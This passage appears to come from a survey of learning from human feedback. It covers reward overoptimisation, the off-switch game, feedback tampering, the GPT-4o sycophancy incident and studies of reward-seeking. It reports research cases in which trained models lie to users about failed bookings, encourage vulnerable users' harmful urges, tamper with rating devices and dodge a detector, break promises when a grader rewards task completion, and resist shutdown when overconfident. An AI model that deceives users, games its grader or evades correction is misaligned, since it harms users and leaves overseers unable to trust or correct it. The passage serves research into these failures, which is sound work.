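In *overoptimisation*, the predicted score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the teacher. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of responses it labelled. They then optimised a language model's responses against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

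They measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the new policy than under the original one. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true gain was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and it has disappeared by the time d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

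More labels and larger reward models reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation and did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

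How far a learner can safely go should depend on how much its teacher has told it. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

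where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln N) above average. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Progress is slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only 41%.

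To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for one based on ln M and 80.3% for one based on √M. They found each peak using the large model's scores, which a developer with only a small reward model wouldn't have. They also selected among existing responses and did not train a new policy.

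Standard tests of reward models detect this problem poorly. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on such tests. When each was used to train a language model, the predicted reward rose steadily in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse at general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by lengthening responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

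*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of this kind, concludes that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. The kitchen example suggests why. A model that misjudges only one plan in 1,000 is 99.9% accurate, but a wide enough search will almost always choose a plan that the model misjudges.

### Ensembles, penalties and fresh labels

One defence is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of doing this are versions or approximations of one formula,

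cautious score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β here controls the caution. Suppose three models give a response 4, 4 and −2. The cautious score is 1.6 when β is 10 and −0.9 when β is 1. It approaches the plain average, 2, as β grows and the lowest score, −2, as β shrinks. A response that all three models score at 1.5 keeps that score throughout, so a cautious learner would prefer it.

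If all three models give a bad response a score of 4, its cautious score is also 4. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when labels are noisy. They work better if their members differ from the start of pretraining, not only in the final stage. But even then the members share some errors, so the ensembles don't eliminate overoptimisation.

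Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that models held closer to their starting point while training on recorded data were more prone to exploiting the reward model when they later trained on their own new responses.

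Some newer penalties use the reward model's internal representations to detect unusual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a second network learns to predict the reward model's representations of typical responses. If it predicts poorly, the response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose representations are far from those of responses produced before reinforcement learning. Such penalties may catch an error shared by every model in an ensemble, but only if the reward model's representation of the response is unusual.

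Fresh labels address the missing data. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Ten stages would add 2.3βd, and a hundred would add 4.6βd. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes α and β stay the same from stage to stage. But it fits the Pong test of Christiano and colleagues, in which training sometimes failed when all the labels were collected at the start.

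### Errors the learner never asks about

Fresh labels help only if some of them concern the behaviour that the model overrates. A learner that asks only when its ensemble disagrees can get stuck in a loop:

1. Every model in the ensemble gives hiding the dishes a score of about 5, because the owner has never rated it.
2. The models agree, so the robot doesn't ask.
3. Training makes the robot hide the dishes more often.
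4. The models retrain on the owner's answers about other things, which leave this score unchanged.

The robot then repeats the cycle with more dishes in the oven. Its average uncertainty may fall as it receives answers, so the designer may think it needs less supervision.

Asking some questions at random breaks the loop. Random questions are slow to find a rare error, but an error becomes more common as the learner exploits it. If the robot asks about a random 1% of its actions, and one action in 10,000 hides a dish, it will ask about a hidden dish once every million actions on average. Once training has raised the share to one in ten, it will ask about one every 1,000 actions, but some of the damage will already have happened.

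Asking these questions may not reduce efficiency much, either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random for training language reward models.

A learner can also ask about the responses it rates most highly, since those ratings are the most likely to be too high. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combines two ways of choosing which response to compare with the one that looks best. One favours other highly rated responses, and the other favours the response for which the result of the comparison is most uncertain. In 38 runs on a mathematical test problem with two variables, an equal mix of the two needed the fewest questions. The paper did not test random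 questions. If the robot asks about two ways of hiding dishes, however, the answer shows only which is less bad, so the robot also needs to ask how its top-rated behaviours compare with ordinary behaviour.

### Goals and mistakes

The robot still has to interpret each answer, and this requires assumptions about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour cannot supply those assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

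1. Behaviour is the product of a goal and a *planner*, which turns any goal into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.
2. Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. Even a learner that could predict everything the owner will ever do could not rule out any goal.
3. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can work out the behaviour from any full explanation, and another can turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation.
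4. The explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

A learner that prefers the simplest explanation will therefore prefer an absurd one. Here are four explanations for an owner who always carries a wet mop round the carpet:

| The owner's goal | The owner's planner |
|---|---|
| Keep the carpet dry | Sensible, with occasional mistakes |
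| Soak the carpet | Always picks the action that serves the goal worst |
| Make exactly these movements | Perfect, but looks only one step ahead |
| None | Produces these movements whatever the goal |

The third premise depends on the programming language in which the learner measures simplicity. A designer could invent a language that represents the sensible explanation with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

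The fourth premise is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. But part of the conclusion holds without this premise. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost no complexity, so the learner can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the owner wants the carpet dry or soaked.

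One objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a learner will need only a few. Asking the owner doesn't remove the need for them, because an answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that people who say they want a dry carpet usually do.

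One such assumption is that the teacher is noisily rational. It rules out the absurd explanations, but it treats every mistake as random, when many human mistakes are systematic.

### How much a wrong assumption matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the model of a person affect the goals a learner infers from demonstrations. In the worst case, if actions can vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose goal the learner gets badly wrong. Such a person would have to behave oddly at exactly the demonstrated actions, which is unlikely in practice.

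Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, which rules out such sudden changes in behaviour. Roughly, it assumes that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla as chocolate becomes more rewarding. In that case,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model,

where c measures how sharply the person's actions distinguish one reward from another. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The assumption is not always true, and the researchers give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

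Researchers simulated people with specific flaws, such as underestimating the role of chance, caring too little about the future or still learning the task. Small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the reward it inferred. The researchers then recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed nearly perfect play was worse at inferring the pad's location, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

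This is good evidence that a better model of people helps, but the improved model came from recordings of the same players, so the experiment doesn't show how to get one. Hong and colleagues also assume that, with the right model of the person, the data identify a single goal, so they don't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a wrong model of the person harmed learning much more than the person's irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller, which it would not do if it knew the person was short-sighted.

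### Demonstrating or teaching

A person may also act differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* teacher, who simply does the task well, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses actions that will instruct the robot. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

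Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher, the probability falls to 33%. If it assumes a pedagogic teacher, the probability falls to zero. When the teacher is actually literal, zero is far too low, and the robot has no reason to ask whether grass is allowed because it is already certain.

Milli and Dragan proved that interpreting a literal person as pedagogic can never do better than interpreting a pedagogic person literally. The proof compares the results of three pairs:

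- A pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with the same robot, because the pedagogic person has adapted their behaviour to help it.
- A literal person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or penalised. In half the conditions, participants were trying to score points, and in the other half they knew that someone would learn from their route. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant.

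One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's accuracy.

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. Suppose a robot has nine records of people who either wanted help or didn't:

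| | Nodded | Shrugged | Frowned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted help (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Didn't want help (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B differs only in assuming that people who don't want help shrug two thirds of the time and frown one third, so it predicts their behaviour less well. Under both models, a nod or a frown reveals the person's wish, but a shrug leaves it uncertain. If the robot assumes that the two wishes are equally common, model A gives a 50% chance that a person who shrugs doesn't want help. Model B gives a 67% chance, which matches the records, because its error about shrugs happens to cancel the robot's error about how common each wish is. A designer should therefore test a feedback model on the goals it infers as well as on the behaviour it predicts.

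### A mistake that is often harmless

If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed rewards, the scores it learns estimate the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when the learner treats these scores as rewards and adds them up.

If the best action in every state scores exactly zero, the mistake does no harm, because the highest possible total is zero and the learner can reach it only by taking the best action every time. In simulations, learners improved faster with these scores than with the true reward, because each score immediately shows whether an action was right.

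As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they don't determine where zero is. If the best actions score slightly above zero, the result can be a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that the learner can repeat to keep collecting reward. If they score slightly below zero, every action lowers the total reward, so a robot that should keep watch all night will try to end its shift early.

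The researchers compared learners that added up the scores with learners that took the highest-scoring action. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from whether any loop of actions had a positive total. Including clips that continue after the task ends, with a reward of zero from then on, moved the best scores closer to zero, but they did not reach it.

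The chatbots of the time avoided this problem because their developers treated each reply as a complete task, and adding a constant to every reply's score doesn't change which reply is best. The constant could matter again if developers train a model to maximise its total score over conversations of varying length.

### Teachers who differ and change

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that no single formula, including the Boltzmann distribution used to model noisily rational teachers, will describe every teacher. It calls for models of people that are *personal*, *contextual* and *dynamic*. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A person's answers may also change during a session as they learn how the system works or get tired.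 The paper sets out 18 research questions but does not propose a model.

Researchers have since made some progress on personal models. Freedman and colleagues' method estimates how reliable each teacher is but assumes that all teachers share the same values. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of individuals. Its ranking of reward models matched their usefulness in practice better than two other tests' rankings did. The rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was still only 0.26 when the models picked the best of several responses and 0.37 when they guided reinforcement learning.

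Work on context and change has been narrower. For example, Teegavarapu and colleagues simulate a supervisor that responds to a robot's recent progress but always follows the same rule.

Lindner and El-Assady expect more realistic models to make learning harder. One reason is that a flexible model gives the learner more ways to explain away an answer. If the owner presses "bad" late in the evening, a robot whose model allows for tiredness can attribute the answer to the hour, when the owner may really have disliked what the robot did. The robot could check by repeating a question the owner answered in the morning. If the answer has changed, the time of day may be affecting the owner's judgement. If it hasn't, the robot has more reason to take the complaint seriously.

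## Learners that influence or aim at the teacher's answers

A cleaning robot with an accurate model of its owner may know that the owner rates its work more harshly when tired. It can use that model to correct for tiredness when it receives a "bad" rating late in the evening. It can also use the same model to get better ratings without cleaning any better, by waiting to ask until morning, when the owner is more lenient.

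A learner *influences* feedback when its behaviour changes the teacher's answer by some means other than the quality of its work. It may choose whom to ask, when to ask or what the teacher sees. It may change the teacher's opinions, or alter the answer after the teacher gives it. More data can reduce overoptimisation of an inaccurate reward model, but it doesn't help with influence, because the learner can also use a more accurate model of the teacher to work out which kinds of influence work.

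### Learning a goal or choosing one

Asking an honest question reveals whether a polish is suitable without making it more likely to be. The robot gave an unfamiliar polish a 40% chance of suiting the table, so it should expect an owner who knows the answer to say "yes" 40% of the time. Its belief after asking will therefore still average 40%.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, apply the same test to a learner that is still finding out what its reward should be. They call the learning process *unriggable* if the reward function that the learner expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. In symbols, the sum

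Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h)

must not depend on the policy π. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and R̄(h) is the average reward function the learner would hold after that history. The same must be true from every point along the way.

In their example, a child will adopt whatever career goal a parent names. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and can score 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. The process is riggable because the child's choice of which parent to ask determines its reward function. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point, it still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1. The child accepts a guaranteed loss by both standards in order to be judged by the easier one. Asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

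The same motive can stop a learner from asking at all. In a small simulated version, each step lowered the score by 0.1, and the child gave both goals equal weight until a parent answered. When both parents would have said "doctor", the child avoided them and went straight for the money. That scored 4.9 with the goals weighted equally. By the doctor goal alone it scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

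An unriggable process can still allow some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if the *other* side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a White victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts.

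One way to achieve this is to define the learner's goal by a situation it can't affect. A designer could tell the learner to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The learner would then find out nothing about its goal by writing its own note. But the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet designers use human teachers in large part so that a goal can be corrected along the way.

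### Asking about an action the learner did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) deals with a narrower problem, in which an action corrupts the rating that follows it. Suppose a robot can mop the floor, which its owner would rate 1, or tamper with the rating device, which the owner would rate 0. Tampering adds 5 to the next rating. A robot rated on what it has just done receives 1 for mopping and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

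*Decoupled approval* separates the action from the question:

1. The learner draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It makes a second, independent draw from the same policy. This is the query action, and the teacher rates how good it would have been in the situation where the learner acted.
3. The rating arrives, along with any corruption caused by the action the learner took.
4. The learner makes the query action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

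If the robot tampers half the time, the extra 5 points are equally likely to be added to the rating for a question about mopping or one about tampering. Mopping gets an average rating of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and tampering gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5. The gap is still 1, as it would be with uncorrupted ratings, so the robot learns to mop. In general, if d is the true rating, c the corruption and k the query action, each update is proportional to (d + c)∇log π(k|s). Because c doesn't depend on k, its average contribution is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k|s). The second average is always zero, so the corruption doesn't change the average update.

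Like TAMER, the learner also maximises only the next rating, so it gains nothing by creating opportunities to tamper later.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, so the agents could change a rating by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
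|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a reward that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

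The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement came from maximising only the next rating, and decoupling then removed at least half of the remaining tampering. The detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. These figures average only two runs per method. A trained network supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could supply it.

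The method depends on corruption raising every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues point out that some actions might raise ratings only for questions about those same actions. Suppose tampering adds 5 points only when the question is about tampering. If the robot tampers half the time, tampering averages 2.5 and is rated higher than mopping. If it tampers a tenth of the time, tampering averages 0.5 and is rated lower than mopping. This fits their suggestion that the method may still work as long as such actions are rare.

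Persuasion is harder to block. A robot that convinces its owner that dirty dishes belong in the oven raises the rating of only that action, and the owner may still believe it when the robot asks its next question. Decoupled approval also needs a teacher who can accurately judge actions they never see carried out.

### When asking is worth it to the learner

A learner may also avoid asking because it expects a refusal. Suppose an action scores 10, the teacher would forbid it with probability 0.7, and asking costs 1. A learner that maximises only the score expects

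- 10 if it acts without asking, and
- 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 if it asks.

The learner won't ask, and removing the penalty for asking would only raise the value of asking from 2 to 3. A better feedback model doesn't help either, because the surer the learner is that the teacher will refuse, the more it expects to lose by asking.

Now suppose that a "no" means the action is really worth −20, and the learner maximises what the action is worth to the teacher. It expects

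- 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11 if it acts without asking, and
- 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = 2 if it asks.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so this learner asks. Both learners make the same prediction about the teacher, but this one treats a refusal as evidence about the action, while the score-maximiser treats it only as an obstacle.

A designer could penalise the score-maximiser for acting without permission, but the expected penalty would have to exceed 8. If people notice only one unapproved action in ten, each penalty would have to exceed 80, and the learner would have a reason to make its actions harder to notice. Consulting a person at random times at least means the learner doesn't decide when to ask.

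### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version of this result. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. A rational person lets the robot continue when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Its advantage over the better of those two is the smaller of

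- the probability that U is positive × the average gain when it is, and
- the probability that U is negative × the average loss when it is.

In the example these are 3 and 14, so waiting is worth 3, or 2 after subtracting 1 for asking the question. The robot must also believe that the person's decision depends on U. If it expects to be switched off at random, as in a power cut, waiting is never better than its best other option.

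Real teachers make mistakes. If the teacher in the example answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 2 − 17e, so the learner should do nothing when e is above about 12%. If the action had only a 20% chance of being bad, acting without asking would be worth 4 and asking would be worth 7 − 12e, so the learner should act without asking when e is above 25%. Acting without permission is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

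The main objection is that a robot can be too sure of its model of the person. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth 10 but predicts a 70% chance of refusal. It must then regard any refusal as a mistake, so it expects 10 from acting and 2 from asking, like the learner that maximises only the score. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible rewards remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon likewise found, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

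A robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants has to include the features the owner cares about. If its model leaves out toxic fumes, it can't interpret the owner's "no" to bleach as a warning about fumes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. It recommends erring toward the more complex model. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that doubts everything can't pick out a useful action to propose.

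Researchers have disagreed about whether a robot that ignores an error-prone person's shutdown command is working properly, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). A robot that is right to ignore the command and one that is wrong to ignore it make the same calculation, so a designer can't tell from the calculation which robot they have built. Carey would prefer systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

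The original game also assumes that the robot and the person see the same things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, since a powerful AI may have private information. In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

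Developers usually train a language model with rewards rather than giving it explicit probabilities for what its users value. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting alone and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned from. Experiments are needed to find out what a model learns from those rewards in practice.

### Training on users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

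The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal the model had just been trained to optimise.

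This case involved real users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no estimate of how much the ratings contributed. The case also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's opinions, since agreeing with people can get good ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery that users later regret, but not with deception they never discover.

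Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model rated the conversations on their behalf, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

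In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users would reward this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and behaved properly with the rest.

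Average scores can miss this kind of targeting. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

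Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed some of them to reward harmful replies. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers argue that even a very small share would be enough for training to produce harmful replies.

### Convincing the evaluator

Paid evaluators have less reason than users to reward flattery, but they may still approve a wrong answer that looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The answers and programs came from models before and after reinforcement learning, and the evaluators didn't know which were which.

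| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. The models were trained with automatic rewards designed to resemble human judgement, and people judged their answers only after training.

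This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original conclusion. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users. The evaluators' results still show that some models can make wrong answers more persuasive, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

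### Aiming at the grader

In much current training, a program called a *grader* scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

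The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough to test this, because a model might reasonably infer that users share the grader's preferences.

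They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Preferences among users, the leadership and the law changed much less.

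In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
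|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it didn't. Its rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. On one coding-style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Reading a model's reasoning would miss some of this behaviour. In a separate set of tests, two of the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

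The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and involve no real users. The method also assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. In most tests on models trained to please a known party, the method correctly identified that party, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

Reward-seeking also makes it hard to interpret a model's questions. A model rewarded for useful clarification questions, like the one Trinh and colleagues trained, might ask because it needs to know what the user meant or because it expects a grader to reward the question. A test that also rewards questions can't distinguish these reasons, but the method of Højmark and colleagues could help. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that graders reward questions and users dislike them, teach another copy the reverse, and see whether both still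 ask about the same missing information.
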